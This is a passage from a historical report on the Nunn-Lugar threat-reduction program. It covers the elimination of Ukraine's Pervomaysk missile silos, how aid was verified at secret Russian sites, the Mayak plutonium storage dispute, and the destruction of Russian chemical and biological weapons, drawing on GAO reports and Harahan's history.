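Equipment made up 45 percent of the aid in 1994 and less than 1 percent in 2000, according to *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. At first the Pentagon sent countries equipment, such as cranes, and hoped they would use it to dismantle their missiles. By 2000 it was paying for services instead, hiring companies to dismantle the missiles.

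GAO attributes the change to the recipients' finances. By the mid-1990s they were falling behind schedule and said they could no longer afford to complete the work. Free cutting tools were of little help to a ministry that could not pay workers to use them. The Pentagon began hiring American companies as integrating contractors, which planned each project and hired local firms for most of the labor. Where a site was too secret for an American company, the Pentagon often contracted directly with a local enterprise. Russian shipyards, for example, dismantled their own submarines under such contracts.

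All the service contracts with enterprises in recipient countries had fixed prices, and the Pentagon paid only after the contractor had reached a milestone and an American government representative had accepted the work. Under a contract that repays a firm's costs, the buyer has to check those costs and bears the risk of overruns. That would have been difficult with a former Soviet missile factory, because an American auditor could hardly have verified its accounts at a time of high inflation. With a fixed price, the auditor only had to check whether the missile had been dismantled. If the work stopped halfway, the Pentagon lost time but kept the money for the unfinished steps.

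Breaking the job into small steps also helped contractors that had no money of their own. A veteran of the submarine work told DVIDS, the American military's media service, that it was a "hand-to-mouth operation at first." He said his team might first offer a shipyard $50,000 for a plan to dismantle a submarine, then pay for the right equipment, and then pay for the dismantling itself.

A fixed price protects a buyer from rising costs, but it does not make the original price fair, and some enterprises had no competitors. At Pavlograd, the directors of two missile plants demanded what Harahan calls exorbitant wage rates for their skilled workers. The method also depended on someone being able to inspect the result, which was fairly easy with a demolished silo but harder with anything a government wanted to hide.

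### Pervomaysk

The missile base at Pervomaysk, about 150 miles south of Kiev, belonged to the 43rd Rocket Army and had two kinds of missile. The SS-19 used liquid fuel and carried six warheads, while the newer SS-24 used solid fuel and carried ten. All 46 of Ukraine's SS-24s were at Pervomaysk, but the country's 130 SS-19s were split between Pervomaysk and a second base at Khmelnitsky, so most SS-19 figures cover both bases.

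The rocket army emptied the silos itself. According to its commander, General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, each SS-19 took eight days. Technicians removed the warhead on the first day, drained the two liquid propellants over the next three, and spent two more removing sensitive equipment. On the seventh day a crane lifted out the missile, and on the eighth a convoy took it to the main base. Guarded trucks carried the warheads to the division's depot, and military trains then took them to Russia, which had agreed to dismantle them. The last train left Ukraine on May 31, 1996.

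Americans did not handle the warheads. When Defense Secretary William Perry visited Pervomaysk in the spring of 1995, the army had already emptied half of its SS-19 regiments and sent more than half of its warheads to Russia, but most of the promised American machinery had still not arrived. About 300 heavy items, including cranes, excavators and road graders, came over the next two years. The Ukrainian defense ministry took custody of the machines and lent them to the American contractor for the demolition work.

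That contractor was Bechtel, a large American engineering company, which won a $25 million contract in September 1995 to manage the destruction of the SS-19 silos and command posts. Its manager in Kiev, Randall Regan, soon disagreed with General Mikhtyuk, who wanted the local firms to hire former rocket officers because the work was dangerous and only they knew the silos. Regan replied that American law required open competition among qualified firms. In the end, Ukrainian companies competed for the contracts, and the winners hired former rocket officers.

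On January 5, 1996, the defense ministers of the United States, Ukraine and Russia turned three keys and blew up Silo 110 at Pervomaysk, the first of the 130 silos (Kozaryn, 1996, *Reaping Wheat, Not War in Central Ukraine*). Before the ceremony, the ministers' plane had clipped a snowbank on landing and thrown its passengers to the floor.

The rest of the demolition was more routine. Workers cut up the silo's steel door for scrap, stripped out the metal and blew up the top of the shaft, usually spending 40 to 44 days at a site. A mining company from Donetsk did the blasting, and another Ukrainian firm cleared away the buildings and fences. The hole then had to stay open for 90 days so that American satellites could confirm the silo's destruction under the START treaty. After that, workers could fill it in. They destroyed 60 silos in 1996, 50 in 1997 and the last 20 in 1998.

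The SS-19 missiles went by rail to Dnipropetrovsk, where another American company, Morrison-Knudsen, had spent 20 months converting an old missile factory. Workers washed out the toxic fuel residue with hot water, steam and nitrogen, and drilled holes in the motors. After American treaty inspectors checked the missiles, the workers shredded them. The factory destroyed 111 missiles between October 1996 and February 1999. Ukraine had given the other 19 to Russia to pay for oil and gas.

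Gene Hicks, the site manager during the factory's conversion, applied the program's payment rule to the workforce. When plant security kept delaying his crews at the gate, he shut down the project and announced that nobody would be paid for days without work. The Ukrainians did not believe him at first, because Soviet workers had kept their wages during stoppages. The plant gave in after two days. Every two weeks Hicks collected $25,000 to $30,000 in hundred-dollar bills from a local bank and counted out each worker's wages in front of the subcontractors' managers.

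President Leonid Kuchma did not decide to give up the SS-24s until May 1997. They were harder to move than the SS-19s because each weighed about 105 tons with its canister and transporter, and some silos were more than 75 kilometers from the base. Ukrainian subcontractors repaired 450 kilometers of road and 71 bridges for the project. Rocket army crews then lifted the missiles out, and Bechtel's subcontractors destroyed the silos.

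The plant in Pavlograd that took the SS-24s apart had once built their motors, and its director would not let Americans watch. Russia still had SS-24s in service, and Ukraine had agreed to protect their secrets. But Morrison-Knudsen was paying the plant on the Pentagon's behalf and needed to know what it was paying for. The two sides asked a Ukrainian missile design bureau to identify points where workers could stop the line and cover the secret parts. The Americans could then come in to confirm the work was complete. The plant finished the job in 2002. The rocket motors went into storage with their fuel still inside, and a project to dispose of the fuel later failed.

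The last explosion at Pervomaysk came on October 30, 2001, a few weeks before the START deadline. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Ukrainian and American civilians set it off and that an American official promised more money to repair the land. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, puts the SS-24 contract with Bechtel at $40 million. It counts 49 silos and three control centers, while Harahan counts 46 silos and five control centers.

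Restoring the land caused a longer argument than blowing up the silos. The Americans had agreed to clear and grade the sites, but Ukrainian ministries wanted them to make the soil fit for farming again, which cost far more. The dispute held up the work until September 1997. Contractors then restored 25 of the SS-19 silo sites that year, 84 in 1998 and 20 in 1999. The total is 129, and the missing site is almost certainly Silo 110, which was ready much sooner than the others. A photograph in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Perry, Shmarov and Grachev plant sunflowers at a former Ukraine missile site* shows the three ministers there on June 4, 1996, five months after the silo was blown up.

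On October 24, 2002, officials marked the restoration of the last SS-24 site, and the land went to the local community for farming. By then Ukraine had disbanded the 43rd Rocket Army. Harahan puts the American contribution to eliminating Ukraine's strategic forces at $471 million over eight years, but gives no separate total for Pervomaysk. Much of the spending in the field went to Ukrainian companies. Regan estimated in 1997 that they were doing 98 percent of the work on Bechtel's projects.

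## How did the United States check the use of its aid at secret sites?

Americans could see the silos they had paid to destroy at Pervomaysk, but they could not enter the Russian nuclear warhead depots for which the United States was buying fences. The umbrella agreement let Americans examine the aid at the place of use only "if possible," but Congress wanted a report every year on whether recipients were using it as intended. The Pentagon needed evidence that would satisfy Congress without revealing what Russia wanted to hide.

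### Visits, audits and intelligence

The Pentagon relied on visits by its project managers, on formal audits and examinations, and on intelligence, as GAO explained in its 2001 report.

Project managers did most of the checking. They went to the sites to watch the work, inspect equipment and decide whether a contractor had earned its next payment. Between October 2000 and February 2001 they made 70 visits, inspecting equipment on 30 of them and formally accepting finished work on 13. On a visit, a manager could see whether a machine was there and being used as intended. But before October 2000, managers had not routinely recorded what they saw. A contractor that maintained all the American equipment also kept a database of each item's location and value.

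Audits and examinations were more formal but usually showed less. As under the 1992 chemical weapons agreement, the team had to give 30 days' notice and could visit each project no more than three times a year. It also needed the host government's approval. On site, the team counted the equipment and read the records of its use. At a business center in Reutov, near Moscow, GAO's staff watched a team check about $270,000 worth of office equipment. At a missile elimination site in Ukraine, a project manager saw 16 of 33 American dump trucks in October 2000, and an audit team saw 17 in December. Both relied on records for the rest. The 30 days' notice also left enough time to return a truck that had been used elsewhere.

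Intelligence analysts gathered what American agencies knew about the aid and wrote a secret annex to the Pentagon's annual report. They also studied whether a project might strengthen the recipient's armed forces, which could not be determined by counting equipment. They did not need the recipient's permission, but because their work was secret, outsiders cannot judge how much it helped.

### Photographs and railcars

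In 1997 the program began buying fences, sensors and alarms for Russian warhead storage sites. Congress insisted that auditors see the equipment in place, but the Russian General Staff would not let them in. That autumn the two sides agreed that Russian officers would photograph it for the Americans.

In Harahan's account, the Russians kept a camera some distance from the storage site, in a locked box sealed by both sides. When an American team arrived, its leader opened the box and handed the camera to a Russian officer, who went to the site, photographed the equipment and returned with pictures showing the date and time. The program supplied the cameras and film. According to GAO, the team also told the Russians how to photograph each item and gave them a unique identifier to include in every picture. The team then compared the pictures with American and Russian inventory lists.

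The identifier and time stamp made it hard to pass off an old photograph as new, and the seals made it hard to tamper with the camera. The sites were remote and the officer had little time, so he could not easily have staged the picture elsewhere. American officials thought this was enough to satisfy Congress, and Senator Lugar persuaded important colleagues to accept it.

The Pentagon accepted photographs as proof that equipment was at sites its staff could not enter. One, which an audit team received in January 2001, showed a "supercontainer" with the Pentagon's identifier taped to its side. The United States had agreed to supply up to 150 of these armored boxes for moving warheads. Another photograph showed a fire truck and a small tractor. The photographs were good evidence that the items existed and that Russia still had them, but weaker evidence of where they were, because no American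 had gone with the photographer. A photograph of a fence also could not show whether its alarms worked or whether the guards responded to them.

Railcars were easier to check because Russia could bring them to a place Americans were allowed to visit. Inspectors could examine the cars there, but not the warheads the cars carried at other times.

Starting in 2000, the program also paid for the warhead trains' journeys. An American logistics company monitored the trains and recommended payments based on the Russian railways' published rates per kilometer. The company could confirm how far the trains had gone, but not what they carried, because it never looked inside the sealed cars. In 2000 the program paid $5 million for about ten trains, which Harahan says carried 800 warheads.

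### What GAO found in 2001

GAO concluded that the Pentagon could account for at least 95 percent of the aid by value. It called this reasonable but not absolute assurance that recipients were using the aid as intended. Most of the rest was equipment at sites where Russia restricted or refused access.

That remainder sounds small because GAO measured it against all the aid. The Pentagon had committed about $2.5 billion by then, but only $340 million of that had gone to equipment. The rest had paid for services and for costs such as travel. Five percent of $2.5 billion is $125 million. If all of that was equipment, the Pentagon could not properly account for up to 37 percent of the equipment it had supplied. The true share may have been much lower, since GAO said only "less than 5 percent." Two percent of all aid, for example, would be about 15 percent of the equipment.

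The overall result was good largely because most of the money went to services, which the Pentagon paid for only after inspecting the work. Americans could not visit some of the equipment they had supplied, including the equipment for storing and moving warheads, where theft would have mattered most.

The Pentagon planned 23 formal audits for 2000 but held only 14. Of the 13 planned in Russia, 7 did not take place. The main reason was a dispute with Russia over the agreement that governed audits. Since 1999 Russia had refused to admit audit teams to sites where it was eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines, or where the program was helping it store fissile material. The Pentagon considered this a violation of Russia's obligations.

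Yet Russia usually let project managers into the same sites. The company that maintained the equipment scheduled 361 visits between May 2000 and April 2001, and its hosts refused only 9, all at sites in Russia for eliminating strategic weapons. Managers and mechanics may have been more welcome partly because they could approve payments and repair cranes, while an audit team had nothing to offer the people it was checking. Kazakhstan also kept an audit team out of two buildings in September 2000, citing security.

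Pentagon officials told GAO that the missing audits did not matter because they had enough information from managers and intelligence. GAO agreed that audits often duplicated the managers' work. It recommended sending audit teams to the projects that other checks covered least, and having them assess both whether the equipment was there and whether the project was working. The Pentagon accepted this and began to score projects on ten criteria to decide which to audit. But Russia was likely to be especially reluctant to allow audits of the projects that most needed them.

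The Pentagon's accounting report for 1999 also reached Congress almost a year late, after members had set the next year's budget. The report had current and complete data on a little over two-thirds of the aid.

### Checking aid and checking disarmament

An audit could show that Russia still had an American crane and was using it to dismantle missiles, but it was not designed to count the missiles Russia had left. For missiles, bombers and submarines, the United States relied on the START treaty's own inspections and satellite checks. Each demolished silo in Ukraine, for example, had to stay open for 90 days so that satellites could observe it. The aid helped the successor states meet their treaty obligations, and these checks showed whether they had done so. Because the checks did not depend on the audits, the United States could confirm that a silo had been destroyed even if a crane went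 missing.

Neither START nor the aid agreements required anyone to dismantle warheads. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (September 1999), American officials had no access to the plants where Russia took warheads apart, or to the process. The program therefore counted "deactivated" warheads, meaning those no longer in service on missiles, bombers or submarines. Americans could verify that a missile was gone, but to learn what had happened to its warheads, they had to rely on Russia's word and on intelligence.

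The United States got closer to the warheads by buying their uranium. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. Several times a year, American inspectors visited the plants where workers cut uranium weapon parts into shavings and turned them into oxide, according to *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium*, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Instruments continuously monitored the pipes where the uranium was diluted. The Americans also read inventory records and measured whether the uranium was weapons grade, though several important measures were still not in place in 1999, according to GAO (1999). Russian inspectors could also visit American plants to check that the fuel went only to peaceful uses.

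Even here, the inspectors saw warhead parts only after Russian workers had dismantled the warheads elsewhere. But this was much more access than Russia allowed at its warhead depots. The sale brought Russia's atomic ministry hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and both countries had to accept inspectors. An aid project offered Russia less money and no right to inspect anything in return.

### Getting into the warhead sites

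The 12th Main Directorate, the branch of Russia's defense ministry that looked after nuclear warheads, wanted American equipment but did not want American visitors. Its commander, General Yevgeny Maslin, proposed a center at Sergiev Posad, northeast of Moscow, where the two sides could test fences, cameras and alarms together and train Russian guards. The center would be fairly open, but a "curtain" would separate it from the real storage sites. The Russians invited foreign journalists when the center opened in November 1999, but the locations of the storage sites were still a state secret under Russian law.

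This arrangement worked for simple equipment, which the directorate could collect in Moscow and install itself, though it had little money and the work went slowly. It was harder to use for full security systems, which by early 2000 the Pentagon estimated would cost $572 million. Someone would have to assess each site's weaknesses before the equipment was ordered, and the Pentagon was unwilling to spend that much on work it could not see. By 2001, Harahan writes, William Moon had run out of warhead security projects he could justify without access to the sites. The directorate kept asking for more, and neither side gave way. Russia made one exception that spring, when it let American contractors manage an installation at Aleysk, a base where it had disbanded a missile division.

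The attacks of September 11, 2001, broke the deadlock, at least on paper. Within weeks the two sides agreed on what access Americans would have, and the Russian General Staff later named eight sites where work could start. Moon's team was about to fly to Moscow in May 2002 when the Bush administration's refusal to certify Russia stopped new contracts. In March 2003 Christoff reported that the Pentagon had made limited progress because Russia had not given access to the sites or contributed enough of its own money.

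The Russian navy was more accommodating. In 1995 its commander asked for help in protecting the uranium fuel for its submarines. Thieves had already stolen some of it. The American Department of Energy did this through the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research center in Moscow. The work went well enough that the navy later let the department improve security at its warhead sites, including inside the bunkers.

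The Russian navy kept tight control. It insisted on an American technical team of four people, and the same team stayed on as the work spread to other sites. Neither side could publish anything without the other's consent. Russian officers inspected each finished project and certified it in writing, and then American representatives inspected it. By early 2003 the department had helped to secure 33 of the 36 navy warhead sites in its plans.

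The navy's example suggests that secrecy alone did not make access impossible. Russian officers probably worried less about a few familiar people who were bound to silence than about a series of audit teams reporting to Congress. The navy had also asked for help because it knew about thefts, while the 12th Main Directorate maintained that its weapons were secure.

Washington set some of the limits itself. In January 2003, new American guidelines generally barred aid to sites that supported deployed nuclear weapons, because it might strengthen Russia's forces. A better fence that protects a warhead from thieves also helps keep it ready for use. The Energy Department then decided against further work at many Russian navy sites where it had already installed its first round of improvements.

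### Buildings with nuclear material

The Energy Department was also trying to protect Russia's fissile material outside weapons. It identified 243 buildings that needed better security, including the stations that monitored alarms. Christoff gives its progress by January 2003:

| Type of site | Buildings needing work | Buildings finished |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites and navy fuel stores | 110 | 85 |
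| Nuclear weapons complex | 133 | 14 |

Most of the material was in the weapons complex, the ten closed cities where Russia made, repaired and dismantled warheads. Russia would not let the department visit or start work in nearly three-quarters of the buildings there. Altogether, the department had helped protect about 228 metric tons, or 38 percent of Russia's estimated 600.

Christoff explains that the department needed access to a building to design its security system, so photographs taken afterwards would not have solved this problem. An engineer has to know where the doors are and how workers move the material before deciding where to put the sensors, and a thief or a spy would want the same information.

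The department and Russia's atomic ministry signed a new access agreement in September 2001, but by early 2003 the department still could not enter any of the sites where it was waiting to begin work. Congress had meanwhile increased the budget. With few new buildings to work on, the department spent most of its money in 2001 and 2002 on other things, including maintaining the systems it had already installed, securing material in transit and helping to write security regulations.

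Access improved after the Bratislava summit of 2005. In November 2008 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency announced that it had finished securing weapons-grade material at a facility at Mayak ahead of a December deadline (NNSA, 2008). GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) reports that the department completed many of its planned improvements over two decades.

But access to a building in 2008 is weak evidence of its condition today. GAO found that since Russia cut back cooperation in 2014, Americans have known little about security at these sites or whether Russia has maintained the equipment they paid for.

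### The dispute over Mayak

The longest argument about access was over a different building at Mayak, a storage facility that the Pentagon paid for. In the early 1990s, Russian officials said they might have to stop dismantling warheads because they lacked secure storage for the material inside. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but the Pentagon agreed to help. It first paid for design work and equipment, then offered to cover half the cost of construction, up to $275 million. In 1998 Russia said it could not pay its half. The Pentagon then took on about 90 percent of the cost, up to $413 million, of a building half the planned size.

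In January 1996 Russia's atomic minister, Viktor Mikhailov, promised measures that would let the United States confirm how Russia used the facility, but the two governments still had to agree on what Americans could measure. The Pentagon wanted to know whether the plutonium came from dismantled warheads, whether Russia might put it back into weapons, and whether it was safe from theft.

The plutonium's origin was the hardest of these to establish. By early 1999, GAO reported, Russia had agreed to measurements that would show whether the plutonium was weapons grade (high in the isotope plutonium-239). Russia also offered written pledges that the plutonium came from weapons. But it would not allow measurements of the plutonium's shape, and it planned to reshape every piece before sending it to Mayak. The Americans asked to measure the pieces before they were reshaped. Russia refused because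 the United States was not paying for anything at the reshaping plant and because the measurements would reveal sensitive information.

Russia said it wanted to keep secrets from inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, most of whose members have no nuclear weapons. This was a reasonable worry, since the shape of a warhead's core is part of its design. But the test that Russia accepted could not show whether the plutonium came from dismantled weapons, which was what the Americans most wanted to know. Russia's last three plutonium production reactors, which did not all close until 2010, were still making weapons-grade plutonium (Kovchegin 2020, *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition*). Russia could have delivered that plutonium and passed the test without dismantling any weapons.

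The negotiators made more progress on preventing reuse. Under a draft agreement, Russia would promise that, except in an emergency, it would negotiate assurances against weapons use before removing any plutonium. The draft would also let Americans inspect the facility six times a year and download data from the sensors that tracked each container. Every year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, check the containers' tags against the records and scan one container from each shaft.

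Those 120 shafts were about 4 percent of the total and could hold almost two metric tons of plutonium, or roughly 16 kilograms each. If Russia had secretly emptied 17 shafts, a random check of 120 would have had about an even chance of including at least one of them. With 57 empty shafts, the chance would have been about 90 percent. The yearly sample would probably have exposed the removal of a ton of plutonium, but not the theft of enough for one bomb. To detect a theft, the Americans would have depended mainly on the facility's own sensors and records.

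The two governments had not signed the draft when the building was finished. Congress had tried to force an agreement by barring the Pentagon from spending any 1998 money on Mayak until the two sides had one, but construction continued. Congress was later unwilling to pay for the second half of the facility without an agreement, and the United States never built it.

In April 2003 the atomic ministry wrote that it would store 25 metric tons of plutonium at Mayak, enough to fill about a quarter of the building. Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz demanded a signed agreement on the facility's use. The Russian minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, replied that Russia had agreed only to cooperate on construction, and that it was for the Russian state to decide how to use the building. A Russian deputy minister formally accepted the building on December 17, 2003, while the two sides still disagreed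 about the number and length of visits and how to take the measurements. No American official attended, because the Pentagon had refused to take part in a ceremony.

The Pentagon had lost bargaining power as the building went up, because it paid for construction as the work progressed and had little left to withhold by the time the building was ready. But Russian officials said that the plutonium was in temporary stores that relied heavily on guards, and it would have stayed there if the Pentagon had stopped paying before the building was finished.

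Russia began loading the facility in July 2006. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* says that the two governments had resolved their disagreements over transparency, access and liability by then. But at the time it was unclear whether they had reached an agreement or the United States had decided that safe storage mattered more.

According to Kovchegin, the 25 tons were still there in 2020 as warhead cores, although Russian officials had said in the 1990s that they would reshape the plutonium before storing it. Russia has promised not to use this plutonium in weapons. It also agreed to dispose of most of it, along with plutonium from the last production reactors, under a separate agreement with the United States on surplus plutonium. Russia suspended that agreement in 2016 before disposing of any, but said it would still not use the plutonium for military purposes.

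## What happened with the chemical and biological weapons?

The Nunn-Lugar program worked on both chemical and biological weapons but got much further with the chemical ones. Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons on September 27, 2017, under international inspection. Nobody can confirm that the Soviet biological weapons program was fully eliminated, because Russia has never given a full account of the program's sites or the germs kept there.

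The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, explains much of the difference. Under it, Russia declared its stockpile, promised to destroy it by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension, and admitted inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Pentagon officials told Christoff that they had good access to the chemical depots because Russia had already declared what was there and foreign inspectors were already visiting. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union had secretly violated it for two decades.

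### The shells at Shchuch'ye

Russia kept its chemical weapons at seven depots. Two held mainly blister agents, such as mustard gas, which burn the skin and lungs. The other five held about 32,000 metric tons of the nerve agents sarin, soman and VX, which stop the nerves from working properly. One drop can kill. Three of the five depots stored the agent in aircraft bombs and spray tanks. The other two, Kizner and Shchuch'ye, stored it in artillery shells, some light enough for one person to carry. A Russian major once showed Senator Lugar that an 85-millimeter shell would fit in a briefcase, according to The Moscow Times' *Facility to Destroy Chemical Weapons Opens*.

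Shchuch'ye, in the Urals, stored about 1.9 million of these shells and 600 rocket and missile warheads, which together held a seventh of Russia's chemical agent. In 1994 the Pentagon began planning a plant there, estimated to cost $750 million, that could destroy 500 metric tons of agent a year. Russia was to provide the gas, water, housing and rail line. It could later enlarge the plant to 1,200 tons a year and copy the design at the other four nerve agent depots.

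The United States was burning most of its own chemical weapons, but Russia preferred a chemical method, which the National Academies' *Tier 1 International Agent-Only Processing Technologies* describes. Machines drill into each shell and drain the agent, which goes into a reactor with a liquid that breaks the chemical bond that makes it toxic. In sarin and soman, this bond joins phosphorus to fluorine, and ethanolamine, an industrial chemical, breaks it in an hour at 110°C. In VX, the bond joins phosphorus to sulfur, and a different solution breaks it in half an hour at slightly over 90°C.

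In the second stage, workers mixed the product of the first stage into hot bitumen, the tar used on roads, and let it harden. This made the agent practically impossible to recover, as the treaty required. American and Russian scientists tested the method together and found that it destroyed more than 99.999 percent of the agent.

The method also produced a lot of waste. A kilogram of VX became about three kilograms of solid, and a kilogram of sarin or soman became five to seven. At those rates, the 5,440 tons of agent at Shchuch'ye would leave 16,000 to 38,000 tons of waste to store in an area that was partly marsh. During tests, American engineers found that the product of the VX process caught fire too easily to meet American safety standards. Russian engineers took several months to change the formula.

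### Freezes and overruns

In 1999 GAO warned that the plant would not finish its work at Shchuch'ye until 2017, ten years after the treaty deadline. Russia would also need more than $3 billion to build plants at the other four nerve agent depots, and its economy had collapsed the year before. Congress then refused to fund the plant in 2000 and 2001, and held back the money for nine months of 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Progress or Problems at CW Destruction Site?*

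Congress provided $20 million to guard the depots instead. The Pentagon spent it on sensors, cameras and fences at Shchuch'ye and Kizner, which it chose because their shells were portable. The fences around individual buildings were only about three feet high because they were mainly meant to stop animals from setting off the alarms. The head of Russia's munitions agency did not object, but said he would rather have the plant, since only destroying the weapons would make them safe for good.

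Congress also set six conditions for funding the plant. Among other things, Russia had to give full and accurate information about its stockpile, spend at least $25 million a year of its own money on destruction, and pass a law providing for the destruction of all nerve agent at a single site. One plant would be cheaper to build than five, but Russia would have to send thousands of tons of nerve agent there by rail, in most cases from more than 500 miles away. In 2003 neither government had a plan for guarding the trains.

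In October 2002 President Bush signed a law that released the withheld money (Kucia 2002, *U.S. Funds Released for Shchuch'ye*). Construction began in March 2003, two years late, and soon ran into new problems, which GAO described in 2006. A senior executive at the main Russian subcontractor had embezzled millions of dollars, and the company went bankrupt in 2005. When Parsons, the American company in charge, looked for a firm to finish the main destruction building, the only complete bid was for $310 million. The Pentagon had budgeted $71 million, and an independent review supported a lower estimate of $56 million. During the search, the delay cost more than $3 million a month in salaries, rent and transport.

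The Russian government added to the delays. American equipment was exempt from tax, but a 2004 reorganization abolished the office that approved the exemptions, and no equipment could come in from the United States for more than six months. Most American staff received six-month visas and had to leave the country to renew them, which had cost about $3 million in travel by late 2005. By then the Pentagon expected the plant to cost more than $1 billion.

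Nunn visited the site before a Senate hearing in April 2007 and reported holes in the roof and buildings sinking into wet ground. The Pentagon was then negotiating to let Russia take over the subcontracting and pay for any further overruns. This would limit the American cost but give the United States less control over a plant it had largely paid for.

The plant began operating on March 5, 2009. It had two destruction buildings, one paid for by the United States and the other by Russia with help from other donors. Arnaudo reports in *CW Destruction Site Begins Operation* that the Russian building started first, using much of the equipment intended for the American building, which Russian subcontractors were still finishing.

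### Who paid

By April 2006 foreign donors had committed almost $2 billion to destroying Russia's chemical weapons. These are GAO's figures, rounded:

| Donor | Commitment ($ million) | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,039 | Shchuch'ye plant |
| Italy | 440 | Pochep plant |
| Germany | 234 | Blister agent plants at Gorny and Kambarka |
| United Kingdom | 141 | Shchuch'ye utilities and equipment |
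| Canada | 89 | Shchuch'ye railway and equipment |
| Others | 45 | Mostly Shchuch'ye |

Nunn's nonprofit, NTI, made one of the smallest contributions but used it to bring in larger ones. It offered $1 million if others would give at least $2 million, and Canada and Britain did (Nunn, *Statement of Sam Nunn on the Opening of Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction*). The money helped pay for an 11-mile railway from the depot to the plant.

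Russia estimated that destroying the whole stockpile would cost $5.6 billion. Foreign commitments came to about 35 percent of that, and the American share to 19 percent.

### Forty years or fourteen?

Russia finished destroying its nerve agent at Kizner in September 2017, fourteen and a half years after Christoff wrote in March 2003 that it would need at least 40 years. OPCW (2017) announced that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 metric tons of its chemical weapons. That figure is the weight of the agent, without the shells and bombs.

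The 2003 estimate assumed that Shchuch'ye would be the only nerve agent plant. Destroying 32,000 tons there would have taken 64 years at 500 tons a year, or 27 years at 1,200. Christoff added that the estimate would hold unless Russia built more plants, which it did. A government plan of October 2005 called for seven, one for each depot, so the nerve agent didn't all have to go to Shchuch'ye. Russia could also destroy the large bombs first, which reduced the tonnage faster than emptying small shells.

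Russia could afford this because its economy had recovered. It spent about $16 million on destroying chemical weapons in 2000 and almost $400 million in 2005. Congress had asked it to spend only $25 million a year. But if Moscow had followed Congress's demand for a single site, destroying the weapons would have taken closer to the estimated 40 years.

Russia still missed the 2012 deadline by five years. When officials opened the plant at Pochep, which was to destroy nearly 19 percent of the stockpile, they admitted that Russia would miss the deadline (The Moscow Times' *Plant for Chemical Weapons Disposal Is Opened*, 2010). The United States took even longer and finished destroying its own stockpile in July 2023.

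The Nunn-Lugar program paid for only a small part of the destruction. In their foreword to Harahan's 2014 history, Nunn and Lugar credit it with neutralizing more than 4,129 metric tons, about a tenth of the Russian stockpile. But this tenth was in small munitions, which worried Washington most because they were the easiest to steal. In 2006 GAO thought Russia might give these munitions lower priority because it needed to destroy tonnage quickly to meet the treaty's deadlines.

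The inspectors could confirm only that Russia had destroyed the weapons it declared, and the Pentagon already doubted in 2003 that the declaration was complete. In March 2018, less than six months after the ceremony at Kizner, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

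### Why biological weapons were harder

The Soviet biological program employed 60,000 people at more than 50 sites. They worked on smallpox, anthrax, plague and other diseases, although the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and said it was over, but Russia did not disclose where all the sites were or what they still held.

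This secrecy made accepting help risky for the institutes. Russia's health ministry ran five antiplague institutes and many field stations, which studied diseases that people catch from animals and kept collections of dangerous germs. Pentagon officials said the ministry feared that taking Nunn-Lugar aid would amount to admitting that these institutes had worked on weapons. Accepting aid for a missile base didn't carry this risk, because the base's purpose was already known.

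The equipment was also harder to judge. A tank that grows anthrax can also grow bacteria for a vaccine, so an inspector who finds one learns little about its owner's intentions. The plant at Pokrov, east of Moscow, made veterinary vaccines, but in Soviet times it had also been a production site for smallpox weapons.

Guards also could not protect germs by counting them. A thief needs many shells or several kilograms of uranium to do great harm, but can grow more bacteria from a tiny sample almost anywhere. Anyone who worked in a laboratory could carry out a sample without anything appearing to be missing. At one former weapons site, GAO's staff found that the room where the germs were kept was secured by a lock and a piece of string pressed into wax. Managers at the Russian institutes said they knew their staff well and would notice if someone became a danger.

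### Stepnogorsk and the closed laboratories

The program did best with a weapons factory at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, which Kazakhstan inherited in 1991 and did not want. The Soviet Union had built it in the early 1980s to produce about 300 metric tons of anthrax within a year if war came. Its main building held ten 20,000-liter fermenters. Kazakhstan let American officials inspect the plant in 1995. After an attempt to convert part of the site to making medicines failed, the United States paid to remove the equipment and demolish the weapons buildings.

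Kazakhstan had little to lose by opening the Stepnogorsk plant. Moscow had run it, so the treaty violation did not embarrass Kazakhstan, and the new government was already giving up its nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan also signed an implementing agreement for biological work, which Russia never did. The fermenters were too large to hide and would have been expensive to replace, so destroying them removed a real capability, but it did not address samples kept elsewhere or what the former staff knew.

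The Pentagon had far less success in Russia. American agencies had joint research projects at 49 biological sites by the end of 2002, but the Pentagon was working at only 14 of them. It was improving security, or preparing to, at four, and had installed equipment at two: Vector, in Siberia, which holds one of the world's two declared stocks of smallpox, and Obolensk, near Moscow, which had genetically engineered anthrax. It had improved the fences, entrances and alarms at both, but had done nothing to stop theft by the staff, which experts considered the greater danger.

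The other two sites were Pokrov and Golitsino, which had worked on animal and plant diseases. Pentagon officials thought some closed institutes probably held more dangerous germs, but these were the sites they could enter. Russia kept them out of the antiplague institutes, a major animal disease institute and four laboratories that had belonged to the defense ministry's weapons program. In August 2002, Lugar helped start talks with one of the four, at Kirov, as control of it was passing to the education ministry. The Pentagon hoped civilian control would make it easier to work there.

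Nobody in Moscow could settle the matter alone, because nine ministries and other organizations controlled parts of the old biological weapons program. In 1999 the Russian government rejected an agreement between the Pentagon and the Russian health ministry, and it later rejected one that would have replaced the Pentagon with the American health department. The Pentagon also started late because it had treated biological weapons as a lower priority than nuclear ones. By September 2002 it had committed only about $14 million to securing Russian biological sites, compared with more than $218 million for the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye.

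### Paying the scientists

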